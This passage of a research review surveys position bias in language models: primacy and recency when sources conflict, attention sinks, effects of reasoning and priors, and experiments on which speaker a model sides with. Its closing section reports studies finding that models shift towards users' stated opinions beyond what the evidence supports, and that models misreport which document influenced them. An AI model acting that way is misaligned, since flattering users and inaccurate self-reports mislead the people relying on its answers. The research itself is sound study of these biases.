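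The table extends the toy case. In the rows with decay, each extra token of distance halves the weight. In the last row, attention is equal again, but each position keeps half of its existing content in every layer.

| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attention, 1 layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Equal attention, 2 layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
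| Equal attention, 3 layers | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Decay, 1 layer | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Decay, 2 layers | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Decay, 3 layers | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Residual connections, 2 layers | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

With the same decay, the last token carries the most weight after one layer, and the first token carries the most after three. Residual connections produce a dip in the middle because they keep the last token's information at its own position, and the first token's information reaches that position through many paths, while the third token has neither advantage.

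### From the toy case to real models

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that early tokens have an advantage even when attention is unequal, as long as every permitted attention weight stays above some minimum, ε. The share of token *j* after *t* layers is then at most *C*(1 − (*j* − 1)ε)^*t*, where *C* is a constant. This limit shrinks with every layer for all tokens except the first, and it shrinks faster for later tokens, so the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added. The same happens more slowly if each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent ones, because information from the first token still passes from token to token across layers.

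Wu and colleagues also calculated that when a decay mask opposes the causal mask, influence peaks about *t*/(e^*m* − 1) tokens before the current one, where *t* is the number of layers and *m* is the strength of the decay. With 30 layers and *m* = 0.1, this is about 285 tokens. In a text of 200 tokens, influence would therefore rise all the way back to the beginning, which is primacy. In a text of 2,000 tokens, it would peak in the last seventh, which would look more like recency. The peak moves further back with more layers and closer to the current token with stronger decay.

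They tested these predictions on small networks trained to find one of eight items and report its label. The items were random vectors, and the right one was equally likely to be in any position. In the test, two positions held identical items, and the researchers compared accuracy when the earlier one had the correct label with accuracy when the later one did. Deeper networks favoured the earlier position more. Both encodings reduced this bias, the decay mask more than the rotary encoding. A dip in the middle appeared only in networks with positional encodings, and only when the training data always put the answer first or last.

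The proof leaves out residual connections, and its main prediction fails in practice, since influence in large models doesn't collapse onto the first token. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) added residual connections to the theory and measured how much attention changed the existing content in each layer. They compared the predictions with each token's actual influence in ten trained models, estimated by how much a tiny change to the token altered the probability of the predicted next word. On average, the theory without residual connections misplaced influence by 62% of the text's length, compared with 9% for the new version. The new version also correctly reproduced the pattern of influence in the models, which was often high at both the start and end of the text.

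Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested their theory by making attention stronger or weaker relative to the residual connections in six models. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in primacy and recency in all 24 comparisons, so its good fit is less likely to be a coincidence.

Chowdhury found that Qwen2 and GPT-2 networks had the dip in the middle even before training, when their parameters were random. Removing the rotary encoding from the untrained Qwen2 made almost no difference. In Qwen2, the strongest position had about 100 times the influence of the weakest before training and about 1,000 times after. The dip in untrained networks seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that a dip requires biased training data. But their small networks had no residual connections, which preserve the last token's influence in Chowdhury's calculation. Training data could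 still deepen a dip that the design creates.

### Primacy without human text

A model could also learn from human writing, such as ranked lists, to favour early text. Researchers can rule out this cause by training a network only on random material.

In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on two tasks from research on human memory, using lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, and the other was to repeat only the last few nouns. Models trained on the first task recalled nearly everything but tended to start from the beginning of the list, as people do. Those trained on the second favoured the end. GPT-2 trained on both tasks together was most accurate at the two ends of the list and least accurate in the middle.

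The first task treated all nouns as equally important, so something else must have caused the preference for the beginning. Salvatore and colleagues therefore gave the task to two networks with different designs. A recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and updates a running summary, showed strong primacy. T5, a transformer whose first half has no causal mask and so can use the whole list in both directions, showed none and was about equally likely to start anywhere in the list. The comparison suggests that one-way processing matters, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

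Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, found primacy in another one-way design. A state-space model also keeps a running summary, but updates it with equations from the study of continuous signals. Morita gave a state-space model a list of up to 256 random numbers, then asked whether particular numbers had been on it. The model was most accurate for the earliest numbers, even though its equations give older input less weight. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, was equally accurate at every position. A transformer made no mistakes, so the test couldn't show whether it had a position bias.

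These experiments show that primacy can arise without habits learned from human text, but such habits may still contribute to it in commercial models, which learn from enormous amounts of that text. One-way processing also doesn't always lead to primacy, as the LSTM shows.

Trained models vary just as much. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, gave seven of them long strings of random tokens in which one token recurred, each time followed by a different token. The string ended with the recurring token, and the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to each of its earlier successors. They averaged the results over thousands of strings, which removed any effect of content. Mistral, a transformer, favoured successors from late in the string, while Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, favoured early ones. As the number of repetitions grew, the successors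 Gemma favoured shifted from the middle of the string to the end. Across the seven models, transformers did not differ consistently from the others.

Results are equally mixed for conflicting statements. In their study of pictures and recordings, Li and colleagues swapped the order of a correct and an incorrect text with no picture present. The effect ranged from 11.4 percentage points in one direction to 55.6 in the other.

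### How the pattern changes as the input grows

Researchers call the dip in a model's accuracy for information in the middle of a long text "lost in the middle". Some studies found this dip and others did not. *Unpacking the bias of large language models*, from MIT News, gives the example of a lawyer using a model to find a phrase in a 30-page affidavit. The model is more likely to find the phrase if it is on the first or last pages.

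In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) traced the disagreement to the length of the input relative to the context window, the most text a model can take in. They tested six open-weight models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They placed a short passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text that filled between 6% and 100% of the window, then asked a question about the passage.

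The dip in the middle was clearest when the input filled up to half of the window. Beyond that, accuracy for passages at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end held up. With a full window, models were often least accurate when the passage came at the beginning. A document that benefits from coming first in a short prompt may therefore lose that advantage in a very long one. Veseli and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the early advantage mainly from short texts, which were more common in training.

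They also asked two kinds of question about each passage. The first could be answered from a single sentence, such as whether Julie is younger than Julian. The second required combining sentences, such as whether Samantha, who is younger than Julie, is also younger than Julian. Qwen-2.5-32B got the second question right 82% of the time when it got the first right, and 38% of the time when it got the first wrong. When the first answer was right, position made much less difference to the second, and almost none in some models. In these tests, position mainly affected whether the model found the information, and had less effect on how it used it.

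### Attention sinks

Models also give the first token far more attention than its content seems to justify, a pattern called an attention sink. Many models insert a marker with no meaning at the start of every text, and according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this marker sometimes receives 20% to 50% of all attention.

The usual explanation is that attention weights must sum to 1, so attention has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. The first token is always available, so the model learns to use it as a default, or "sink". Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this is useful to the model. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews one account in which a sink lets a layer leave a token almost unchanged, which limits how much the tokens mix. The review also notes a newer finding that the sink carries some general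 information about the input.

Attention sinks depend on position more than on meaning. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces them to a signal that marks the first position. Disrupting any part of this mechanism weakened or removed the sink, and transplanting it to another position moved the sink there. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Mamba, a state-space model, where the first token's pull grew with depth.

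High attention to the first token is therefore poor evidence that a model has adopted an early claim. In the doctor's prompt, the first token would be a start marker or part of the system prompt, so swapping the two trial reports wouldn't move it. A token's contribution also depends on the information it supplies, which the model multiplies by the attention weight. If a marker receives a weight of 0.5 and the word "harmless" receives 0.1, but the marker supplies a hundredth as much information, "harmless" still contributes 20 times as much.

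Sinks may still contribute to primacy indirectly. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers with strong sinks in their GPT-2 models, primacy disappeared. Recall also got worse across the whole list, but performance on a task that required repeating only the last few nouns did not change significantly. Disrupting entire layers may also remove functions other than the sink. The experiment shows only that sinks help a model retrieve nouns, not that they affect which claims it accepts.

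### From finding a claim to believing it

Most of the evidence on mechanisms also leaves open whether a model accepts the early claims that influence it. A model can find an early claim easily and still reject it. If the first document calls vaping harmless and the second describes a lung disease it causes, the model may use the first document mainly to explain why its claim is wrong. Herasimchyk and colleagues' measure of influence has no sign, so it would be high whether the early claim made the answer "yes" more or less likely. They leave the link between influence and task performance to future work. Likewise, the 0.79 in the toy case is a share of a mixture, not the probability that the first report is right.

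Igoe and colleagues tested the effect of position more directly by putting the same piece of evidence in the first, fourth, seventh or tenth of ten slots, filling the others with neutral text, and recording the model's stated belief. Having the model write out its reasoning reduced the extra effect of the first slot by about 0.11 nats in Qwen3, though the error range nearly included zero, and by 0.10 nats in a model they had trained. This may help because written reasoning can repeat early evidence close to the answer. The experiment shows that position can affect a model's beliefs as well as its retrieval, but it doesn't identify the mechanism inside the model.

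Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, come closest to connecting the two. They built 5,781 test items with conflicting evidence. Some required the correct answer, and others required a balanced summary of views or facts that were all legitimate. To estimate how much each piece of evidence contributed to a summary, they measured how much more probable the summary became when a separate model was given that piece. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised documents about different people or things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the total contribution, although there were about three documents on average. Shuffling the evidence did not remove the advantage of the first position.

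To look inside the model, the researchers gave it each piece of evidence alone and recorded the list of numbers at the last position in every layer. They averaged these lists to get a neutral reference point. When one prompt contained all the evidence, the resulting list was closer to the one for the first piece, in every layer, than expected if the model favoured no piece.

The researchers then tried steering, which adds a correction to the lists while the model writes. The correction points from the usual list for combined evidence towards the neutral centre. They calculated it from a fifth of the items and tested it on the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 19.5% to 38.7% on items where facts had changed over time, and from 27.5% to 35.4% on items containing misinformation. Its summaries also drew on the evidence more evenly. GPT-OSS-20B, the only other model they steered, improved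 on most tasks, but its accuracy on the items about changing facts rose only from 63.2% to 64.1%.

The researchers changed the model's internal state and its answers changed too, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between attention and answers. But much of the gain may be unrelated to order. Yang and colleagues also tried a correction that makes a model rely more on its context in general, and it raised Llama's accuracy on changing facts to 34.7%, a gain about four-fifths as large. The neutral centre also comes from prompts with a single piece of evidence, which are shorter and contain no conflict, so moving the internal state towards it may change more than the balance between early and late text.

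A summary can also describe the first view at length without endorsing it, so the summaries are limited evidence of what the model believes. A more decisive test would steer the model against its internal lean towards the first report while it judges two conflicting reports, presented in both orders. If that lean causes the model to believe the first report, steering should reduce the order effect in the log-odds without changing how much the model prefers either report for its content.

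## Which claim a model believes when its sources conflict

Two conflicting documents test the effect of order more cleanly than a conversation does. The context contains no user opinion to agree with and no earlier answer from the model, so sycophancy and consistency with past answers can't explain why the model's answer changes when the order of the documents changes. Such conflicts are also common, because many chat services add web search results to the context before answering, and a search on a contested question usually returns pages on both sides.

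Most experiments with two ordinary texts have found primacy. Experiments that set a text against numbers, a picture or a recording have mostly found recency, and in a few the direction depended on the model.

### GroupQA: contested questions and web pages

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 contested yes/no questions and 15,058 relevant documents. GPT-4o wrote the questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory and whether nuclear power counts as renewable. For each question, Naphade searched Google for the claim and its negation, then kept the most relevant paragraph from each page. Two models labelled the paragraphs as supporting yes or no, and a manual check of 100 labels found 99% correct. The average question has about nine paragraphs, split almost evenly between the two sides. The paragraphs include no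 web address or date, so a model can judge them only by their text.

Naphade first recorded each model's answer without any documents (its prior answer). Each model then saw one paragraph that agreed with this answer and one that contradicted it, in both orders. The models generally kept their prior answer more often when the agreeing paragraph came first, which is a primacy effect. The difference was 3.5% in Llama-3.1-70B, with no margin of error reported. If that means percentage points, the model kept about 35 more prior answers per thousand when the agreeing paragraph came first, though order may have changed more answers in both directions that cancelled out. Naphade concludes that the first few documents in a group have disproportionate influence, but this test used pairs, so it is weak evidence about a list of nine documents.

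### Repetition and reasoning in GroupQA

Repetition had a larger effect. Naphade gave the models up to ten paragraphs, all contradicting their prior answer, and recorded whether the answer changed. The paragraphs either came from different pages or were all paraphrases of a single paragraph, which a GPT-4o model had written. The paraphrases changed Llama-3.1-70B's answer in 69.8% of cases, compared with 62.9% for the distinct paragraphs. The other three models showed the same pattern, with gaps of 6 to 12 percentage points.

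Under Bayes' rule, paraphrases of a source should barely change a reader's belief in its claim. Once the reader has seen the original, a paraphrase is about equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it adds close to 0 nats of evidence. A second independent source should add more.

However, the comparison may overstate the effect. The average question has only four or five paragraphs on each side, so there may not have been ten distinct paragraphs to use, while GPT-4o could keep producing paraphrases. This would fit another of Naphade's results, that distinct evidence changed more of Llama's answers when the prompt had only one or two paragraphs, but paraphrases overtook it as the list grew. GPT-4o's paraphrases may also be clearer than text taken from a web page.

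Repetition mattered less when the prompt already contained a paragraph from each side. Models changed their answers less often in this setting, and in Llama-3.1-70B distinct evidence became more effective than paraphrases. In some tests with smaller models, paraphrases still had more influence.

Asking the models to reason step by step moved their average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. Naphade takes this to mean that the reasoning mostly justified an answer the model had already reached. The design makes that outcome likely, because the model was told to reason after it had given its first answer, and a commitment effect could have kept it from changing that answer. The test also did not compare answers in different orders, so it does not show whether reasoning weakens primacy.

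Models were also poor at reporting what had influenced them. Naphade removed each paragraph in turn to find the one that influenced the answer most, and separately asked Llama-3.1-70B to name it. On 200 questions, the model named the right paragraph 26% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing among nine. Asking a model whether order affected its answer is therefore unlikely to replace a swap test.

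### Primacy in health answers, news summaries and short notes

On Han and colleagues' health questions, an incorrect web page lowered accuracy more than twice as much, on average, when it came before the correct page as when it came after. The six models averaged 0.916 accuracy with only the correct page in the prompt and 0.425 with only the incorrect one. Adding the incorrect page after the correct one lowered accuracy by 0.091, and adding it before lowered accuracy by 0.202. The first page's advantage was statistically significant in every model except Qwen3.5-9B, whose gap of 2.1 percentage points could be due to chance.

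One of their questions is whether exercise can lower cholesterol. The correct page recommends exercise for improving cholesterol levels, and the incorrect page claims that exercise doesn't directly lower cholesterol. Qwen3-8B answered yes with the correct page first and no with the incorrect page first, each with a probability of nearly 100%. The log-odds of "yes" were 9.44 in the first order and −14.00 in the second. The order effect was therefore 11.72 nats, and averaging over the two orders leaves a lean of 2.28 nats towards "no". Han and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it is far more extreme than a typical one, but it shows that an order effect can be much larger than needed to break a tie.

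Summaries can also resemble the first document more than the others. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) arranged 120 news articles about abortion into 40 sets of three articles of similar length, with one in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview for each of the six possible orders of each set, and Ma measured how closely each overview matched each article.

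The result depended on the measure. BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning, was 0.021 to 0.038 higher for an article in first place than for the same kind of article in second or third place. This held for all three stances, and second and third place did not differ. Position accounted for 4% to 7% of the variation in BERTScore values. But ROUGE-L, which counts shared wording, and SummaC, which estimates whether an article supports the overview's statements, showed no significant effect. The overviews may have taken their framing or opening topic from the first article without making more claims that it supports. None of the measures can detect whether an overview takes a side, so this is evidence about emphasis more than about belief.

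The most consistent primacy effect comes from a very small test. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, two short notes, one more recent than the other, and asked it which recommendation to follow. The notes recommended different things, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall" for managing a project. Fitch tested 13 word pairs, each in four versions that covered both orders of the notes and both assignments of the words to them, so any general preference for one of the words cancels out. In a pilot that did not use all four versions, such a preference produced a false effect of 1.58 nats.

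Fitch repeated the test under ten conditions that differed only in wording. All ten showed primacy, but its size ranged from 0.172 to 0.884 nats. If the notes were otherwise evenly matched, the first recommendation would have a probability of 0.543 in the weakest condition and 0.708 in the strongest. The strongest condition used neutral headings such as "Document A" and notes that were identical except for the recommended word. Phrasing the two notes differently reduced the effect by 0.250 nats. (This comparison is not perfectly clean, because Fitch could swap the two phrasings between the notes only when they differed.)

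The experiment also tested whether primacy arises because both notes contain "is" followed by the recommended word, and the model copies the word that follows the first "is". If so, removing this phrase should weaken primacy. Removing it strengthened primacy by 0.400 nats with neutral headings and made no significant difference with headings that named the kind of source.

The wording of the notes could also matter more than their order. Presenting one note as a fresh team update and the other as an official guideline, through headings and sentences, moved the answer by 1.054 nats towards the update, while position moved it by 0.265. A statement such as "Gemma favours the first document by half a nat" would therefore apply only to one prompt. The direction of the position effect was stable, but it was tested on only one small model, one type of question and 13 pairs of project-management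 terms.

### Recency when text competes with numbers, pictures or speech

In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, seven open-weight models had to predict whether a risk score would be above or below 0.5 at the next step. They received a series of 16 past values and a written summary of a trend. One source pointed to the correct prediction and the other to the opposite. The models were very accurate when given either source alone, so their errors under conflict came mainly from following the wrong source.

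Accuracy was generally higher when the correct source came second, a recency effect. Qwen3 models favoured the numbers in either position, but the written summary benefited much more from coming second. In some tests with a correct summary and misleading numbers, the larger Qwen3 models did worse than chance. Llama and Mistral models relied more on the summary.

Order had its strongest effect when one source was a set of observations and the other was a forecast from an outside tool. The prompt said the tool had analysed the same observations, and the forecast was always wrong. When the forecast came last, Gemma and Qwen3 models often got almost no answers right, even though the observations alone were enough to get nearly all of them right. They did much better when the forecast came first. Llama and Mistral, which relied less on the forecast, often stayed accurate. In this case, order seems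 to amplify a model's existing tendency to favour one source.

Every model tested with pictures or recordings showed a recency effect. Li and colleagues tested six models, three on vision and three on speech, using 240 examples from each of four datasets. They told each model to answer from an attached picture or recording, and included a written description that contradicted it on one point, such as the colour of a cup. Moving the attachment from first to last raised the share of answers that followed it by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points across twelve combinations of model and dataset, a recency effect of 0.21 to 2.39 nats in log-odds. This also moved the description from last to first, so the description had less influence when it came earlier.

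A control suggests that the conflict is responsible. When the description was about something unrelated, the same swap changed accuracy by between −2.1 and 5.8 points. After subtracting these changes, the later attachment still had an advantage of at least 9.4 points in every combination. In the vision tests, adding a more explicit instruction to trust the image in case of conflict left between 89% and 145% of the original effect.

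An earlier study had found the opposite for pictures, a primacy effect, but Li and colleagues attributed it to the position of the instructions. In that study, the instructions and a warning about unreliable text moved along with the written description. Li and colleagues ran both designs on 807 examples with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. When the instructions moved with the text, the share of answers that followed the picture fell by 28.6 percentage points when the picture came last. When the instructions stayed at the start, putting the picture last raised that share by 9.5 points.

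### Results that differ between models

In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on conflicts between written passages and facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a short triple such as "Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City". Each of the 802 questions came with a correct source and an incorrect one. The triples were wrong in half of the tests and the passages in the other half. The researchers scored answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missing and wrong answers, and compared the scores for the two orders in which the sources could appear.

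GPT-4o and two Mistral models scored higher when the correct source came first, whichever source that was. Five models, including two Llama models and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored higher when it came last. For the other four, the better order depended on which source was wrong. Qwen3-8B scored 19.7 points higher with the correct passages before the incorrect triples than after them, the largest gap of all, but order made almost no difference to it when the passages were wrong. The gaps have no margins of error, and the smallest may be noise. Even so, given the same questions and evidence, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 7.7 points higher with the correct passages last, while Open-Mistral-7B scored 9.8 points higher with them first.

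GPT-4o also leaned in opposite directions in the two versions of Asch's test that Hämäläinen ran. When it rated the candidates separately, it gave the higher rating to the candidate whose bad traits came first in 23% of pairs and to the other in 9.5%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 17.5% and 5%. When GPT-4o had to choose between the two candidates, it leaned the other way. One difference between the tasks is that a model choosing between candidates can see that their traits are identical, which Claude gave as its reason for declining to choose.

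The most recent models showed almost no order effect when they weighed scientific evidence. Igoe and colleagues moved one strong supporting result among ten slots, using 256 hypotheses in each of three areas of biology. They compared a model's stated belief when the result came first with the average for the later slots. In Qwen3 without reasoning, belief was 0.16 nats higher when the result came first. The difference was −0.01 nats in GPT-5.6-sol, with an error range that included zero, and −0.06 nats in Claude Opus 5, so belief there was slightly lower when the result came first. Starting from a probability of 0.5, 0.06 nats is about 1.5 percentage points. Of the seven model versions tested, four showed primacy, two showed the reverse and one showed neither.

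This test measured where in the prompt a model gives evidence the most weight, but nothing in the prompt contradicted the evidence. In a second test, the researchers gave each model a supporting result, then an equal and opposite one, then both together. If a model combines evidence consistently, the change in log-odds from the pair equals the sum of the two separate changes. The researchers averaged the pair over both orders so that order could not affect the result. Qwen3 without reasoning departed from the sum by 1.74 nats, about eleven times its position effect. Claude Opus 5 departed from it by 0.36 nats and GPT-5.6-sol by 0.06. For most of these models, the departure was larger than the position effect.

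The table compares the studies. The sizes are in different units and are not directly comparable across rows.

| Study and task | Models | Design | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naphade: contested questions | Four, with a figure for Llama-3.1-70B | One paragraph for each side, swapped | Primacy | Prior answer kept 3.5% more often |
| Han and colleagues: health questions | Six open-weight models | Correct and incorrect page, swapped | Primacy | 2.1 to 19.3 points of accuracy |
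| Ma: news summaries | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Three articles in six orders | Primacy on one of three measures | 0.021 to 0.038 in BERTScore |
| Fitch: conflicting notes | Gemma 4-e4b | Two notes, swapped, in ten wordings | Primacy | 0.172 to 0.884 nats |
| *When Text and Numbers Disagree*: risk predictions | Seven open-weight models | Summary, numbers or forecast, swapped | Mostly recency | Largest with forecasts |
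| Li and colleagues: pictures or speech against text | Six models | Attachment and description, swapped | Recency | 9.8 to 28.1 points; 0.21 to 2.39 nats |
| Zhao and colleagues: passages against database facts | Twelve models | Correct and incorrect source, swapped | Primacy in three, recency in five, mixed in four | Up to 19.7 points of F1 |
| Hämäläinen: candidates rated separately | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Good traits first or last | Recency where ratings differed | Net 12.5% to 57.5% of pairs |
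| Igoe and colleagues: biological hypotheses | Seven versions, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 | One result in four of ten slots | Primacy in four, the reverse in two, neither in one | 0.23 to −0.06 nats |

### Modality

The results of these studies differ most clearly by modality, the form in which a source presents its content. All four studies of conflicting or competing documents in ordinary prose found at least some primacy, while both studies that paired prose with numbers, pictures or speech found recency.

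The comparison within one study is more convincing because the models stay the same. All three vision models that Li and colleagues tested favoured the picture more when it came last. When the researchers removed the picture and swapped the order of a correct and an incorrect text, the direction of the order effect varied. Pairing a picture with text made the recency effect uniform, but the medium itself may not be the reason. A picture takes up many more tokens than a one-line description, so the two sources also differ in length and in how far each pushes the other from the question.

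Modality can't be the whole explanation either. Zhao and colleagues found both primacy and recency with database triples and prose passages, which differ in form, and Hämäläinen's plain-text lists of traits produced recency. The two studies that found uniform or nearly uniform recency used fairly small open-weight models that had to answer immediately, so their results may not carry over to larger models that reason first.

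### Timing of the question

If the question comes before the documents, the model can look for the answer as it processes each one. If the question comes after them, the model processes the documents without having the exact question, and the later document is closer to the question.

Across these studies, the position of the question doesn't predict whether the effect is primacy or recency. Han and colleagues put the question first and found primacy, as did Naphade, but Hämäläinen also put it first and found recency in the separate ratings. Fitch put the question last and found primacy, while Li and colleagues put it last and found recency. These studies differ in many other ways, so position could still matter within a single task. Li and colleagues reversed the effect by moving the instructions, which makes this likely, at least for instructions.

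Timing can also refer to when a researcher asks for a judgment, either after every item or only once at the end. According to the belief-adjustment model, people tend to show recency when they judge after every item, and primacy when they judge once after a short, simple series. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths tested whether models follow the same rule. Many of the models diverged from people, and newer models had stronger position biases than their predecessors. The abstract does not specify which timing produced which bias in the models.

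If models simply reversed the human rule, they would show recency when asked once at the end. They did so with the pictures and numbers, but not with the health pages, the web paragraphs or Fitch's notes, where they also answered only once. Asking after every item also puts the model's earlier answers into the context, so sticking to those answers could look like primacy. A fair comparison would need a version in which the model can't see its earlier answers.

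The finding about newer models also contrasts with the tiny effects in GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, and with the results on the health questions, where Qwen3.5-9B had a smaller gap than the two older Qwen models. The tasks differ, and a model may be more consistent with experimental results that report effect sizes than with material that calls for an overall impression. Release date alone is a poor guide to how strongly order affects a model.

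### Strength of the prior

When a model has a strong prior, the order of the documents is less likely to change its answer, even if order shifts the log-odds by the same amount. Suppose two documents support "yes" and "no" equally strongly, and coming first adds 0.4 nats to a document's claim. A model with a prior of 0.2 nats in favour of "yes" will give "yes" a probability of 0.65 when the document supporting it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second, so its answer changes. With a prior of 2 nats, the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.83, and the answer is "yes" both times. Counting changed answers would therefore reveal an order effect only for the model with the weaker prior.

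Naphade tested ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger ones generally moved less from their prior when given documents. On the fitted curve, the average movement in probability falls from 0.18 at 1 billion parameters to 0.12 at 70 billion, though individual models vary a lot. A larger model could therefore change fewer answers than a smaller one without weighing the two documents any more evenly.

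Nothing in the example turns primacy into recency, though, and the data give little reason to expect such a reversal. Among the models in the health study, Qwen3.5-9B was the most accurate without documents and had the smallest order effect, but Qwen3-8B was the second most accurate and had the second largest order effect. Average accuracy only roughly reflects how strong a model's prior is on each question, so a better test would group questions by the model's log-odds before it reads any documents.

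### Reasoning

Reasoning before the answer seems to shrink order effects. In the scientific test, it reduced the first slot's advantage by about 0.1 nats, which left that slot at a slight disadvantage in one of the trained models. In the test with database facts, the gap between the two orders averaged 3.3 points for the three reasoning models and 6.1 points for the other nine when the triples were wrong. When the passages were wrong, the averages were 0.6 and 2.9 points. DeepSeek-V3.2, which was in both groups, scored higher with the correct source last in both modes, but with reasoning its gap fell from 7.7 to 4.2 points for wrong triples and from 3.3 to 1.5 points for wrong passages.

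A smaller order effect can accompany a new preference for one source, because a model that always favors the longer source gives the same answer in both orders. When Zhao and colleagues asked models to reason step by step about a conflict, the models often chose the passages because these gave more detail. In one example, GPT-4o had a correct triple saying that Nixon died in New York and a false passage saying that he died in Los Angeles. It listed both cities when asked directly, but only Los Angeles after reasoning.

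Much of the evidence for both primacy and recency comes from models that answered without reasoning first. Han and colleagues switched off reasoning in the two Qwen models that use it by default, and Fitch measured the probability of the next word. The models that made predictions from text and numbers also answered without reasoning. The effects in these studies are probably larger than what users of a reasoning model would see on the same material.

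### Uncertainty

A model's confidence in its final answer is a poor guide to whether the order of its sources affected that answer. In the health study, putting the incorrect page first lowered average accuracy by 0.111 but average confidence by only 0.011. Models also don't seem to overlook the conflict, since those that Naphade tested recognised that the documents contradicted each other about 90% of the time.

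A model's final confidence is a misleading guide to which claim it believes, because the order of the documents affects it. A user who asked the cholesterol question once would get a nearly certain answer, with no sign that reversing the two pages would have produced an equally certain opposite answer. A better guide is whether the model's lean toward one claim, averaged over both orders, is larger than the order effect.

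## Which speaker a model sides with

In a conversation, unlike in two pasted documents, the opinions belong to people. Suppose a doctor writes that a drug lowers blood pressure, adds that a colleague disagrees, and asks the model who is right. The model may side with the doctor because the doctor is the user, because the doctor's view came first, or because that view has better support.

Experiments with disagreeing speakers give little support to the hypothesis that a model sides with whoever states a position first. Where speaking order has a consistent effect, it favours the last speaker more often than the first, and the speaker's identity often matters more than the order.

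### Three meanings of "first"

"First" can mean before a rival's claim, as when the doctor's opinion comes before the colleague's. Swapping the two opinions directly tests whether their order affects which speaker the model sides with. This is the only sense of "first" that involves competing speakers.

Coming first can also mean coming before the question. A doctor might write "I'm told this drug works" and then ask whether it does, or ask first and then add the remark. Comparing the two orders requires only one speaker. Moving the remark also changes its distance from the answer.

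Finally, one claim can come in an earlier turn than the other. Usually, the model answers a question and the user then objects. If the model keeps its answer, it may be showing a commitment effect, because the earlier claim is also its own. If it gives the answer up, it may be responding to the user's status or to the demand for a new answer, as well as to the objection's later position.

### A two-by-two design

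To separate the speaker from the position, a researcher can take one claim and vary two things: whether the user or another person states it, and whether it comes before or after the rival claim. The other speaker always takes the rival claim. The log-odds that the model sides with the speaker who states the claim are then:

log-odds = content ± user effect ± position effect ± interaction

The content term, *c*, covers the evidence and the model's own knowledge. The user effect, *u*, is added when the user states the claim and subtracted when the other person does. The position effect, *p*, is added when the claim comes first and subtracted when it comes last, so a positive *p* means primacy. The interaction, *i*, allows the effect of position to differ depending on who states the claim.

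| Who states the claim | Claim comes first | Claim comes last |
|---|---|---|
| The user | *c* + *u* + *p* + *i* | *c* + *u* − *p* − *i* |
| The other person | *c* − *u* + *p* − *i* | *c* − *u* − *p* + *i* |

Suppose the doctor is the user and has evidence as good as the colleague's. Being the user adds 0.5 nats to the log-odds that the model sides with the doctor, and a recency effect adds 0.3 nats if the doctor speaks last and subtracts 0.3 if the doctor speaks first, with no interaction between the two effects. The probability that the model sides with the doctor is then 0.69 when the doctor speaks last and 0.55 when the doctor speaks first. A researcher who tested only prompts in which the user speaks last might attribute the 0.69 entirely to sycophancy, although the user effect alone would give 0.62.

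If the colleague states the claim last, the doctor must have stated the rival claim first, so any advantage one speaker gets from the order is a disadvantage for the other. The interaction across the four prompts can therefore show only that order matters more when the user is right than when the user is wrong. Testing whether order matters more for users than for people in general requires a comparison in which neither speaker is the user.

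A user's opinion is evidence, so a model that moves a little towards it may be acting reasonably. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, therefore compared three versions of each prompt: one without any opinion, one in which an unnamed person predicts an outcome, and one in which "I" predict it. They used the difference between a model's answers to the last two to estimate how much extra weight it gives the user. They tested uncertain questions, such as how a negotiation will end or whether an action is moral, and found that models shifted towards users' opinions more than their ordinary response to evidence would explain.

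### Bets between a user and a friend

Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, used almost exactly this design. They took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one for each. The user describes a bet with a friend, for example over whether humans have 24 ribs or 12, and asks who wins. Each question had four prompts, which varied who gave the correct answer and whose answer came first.

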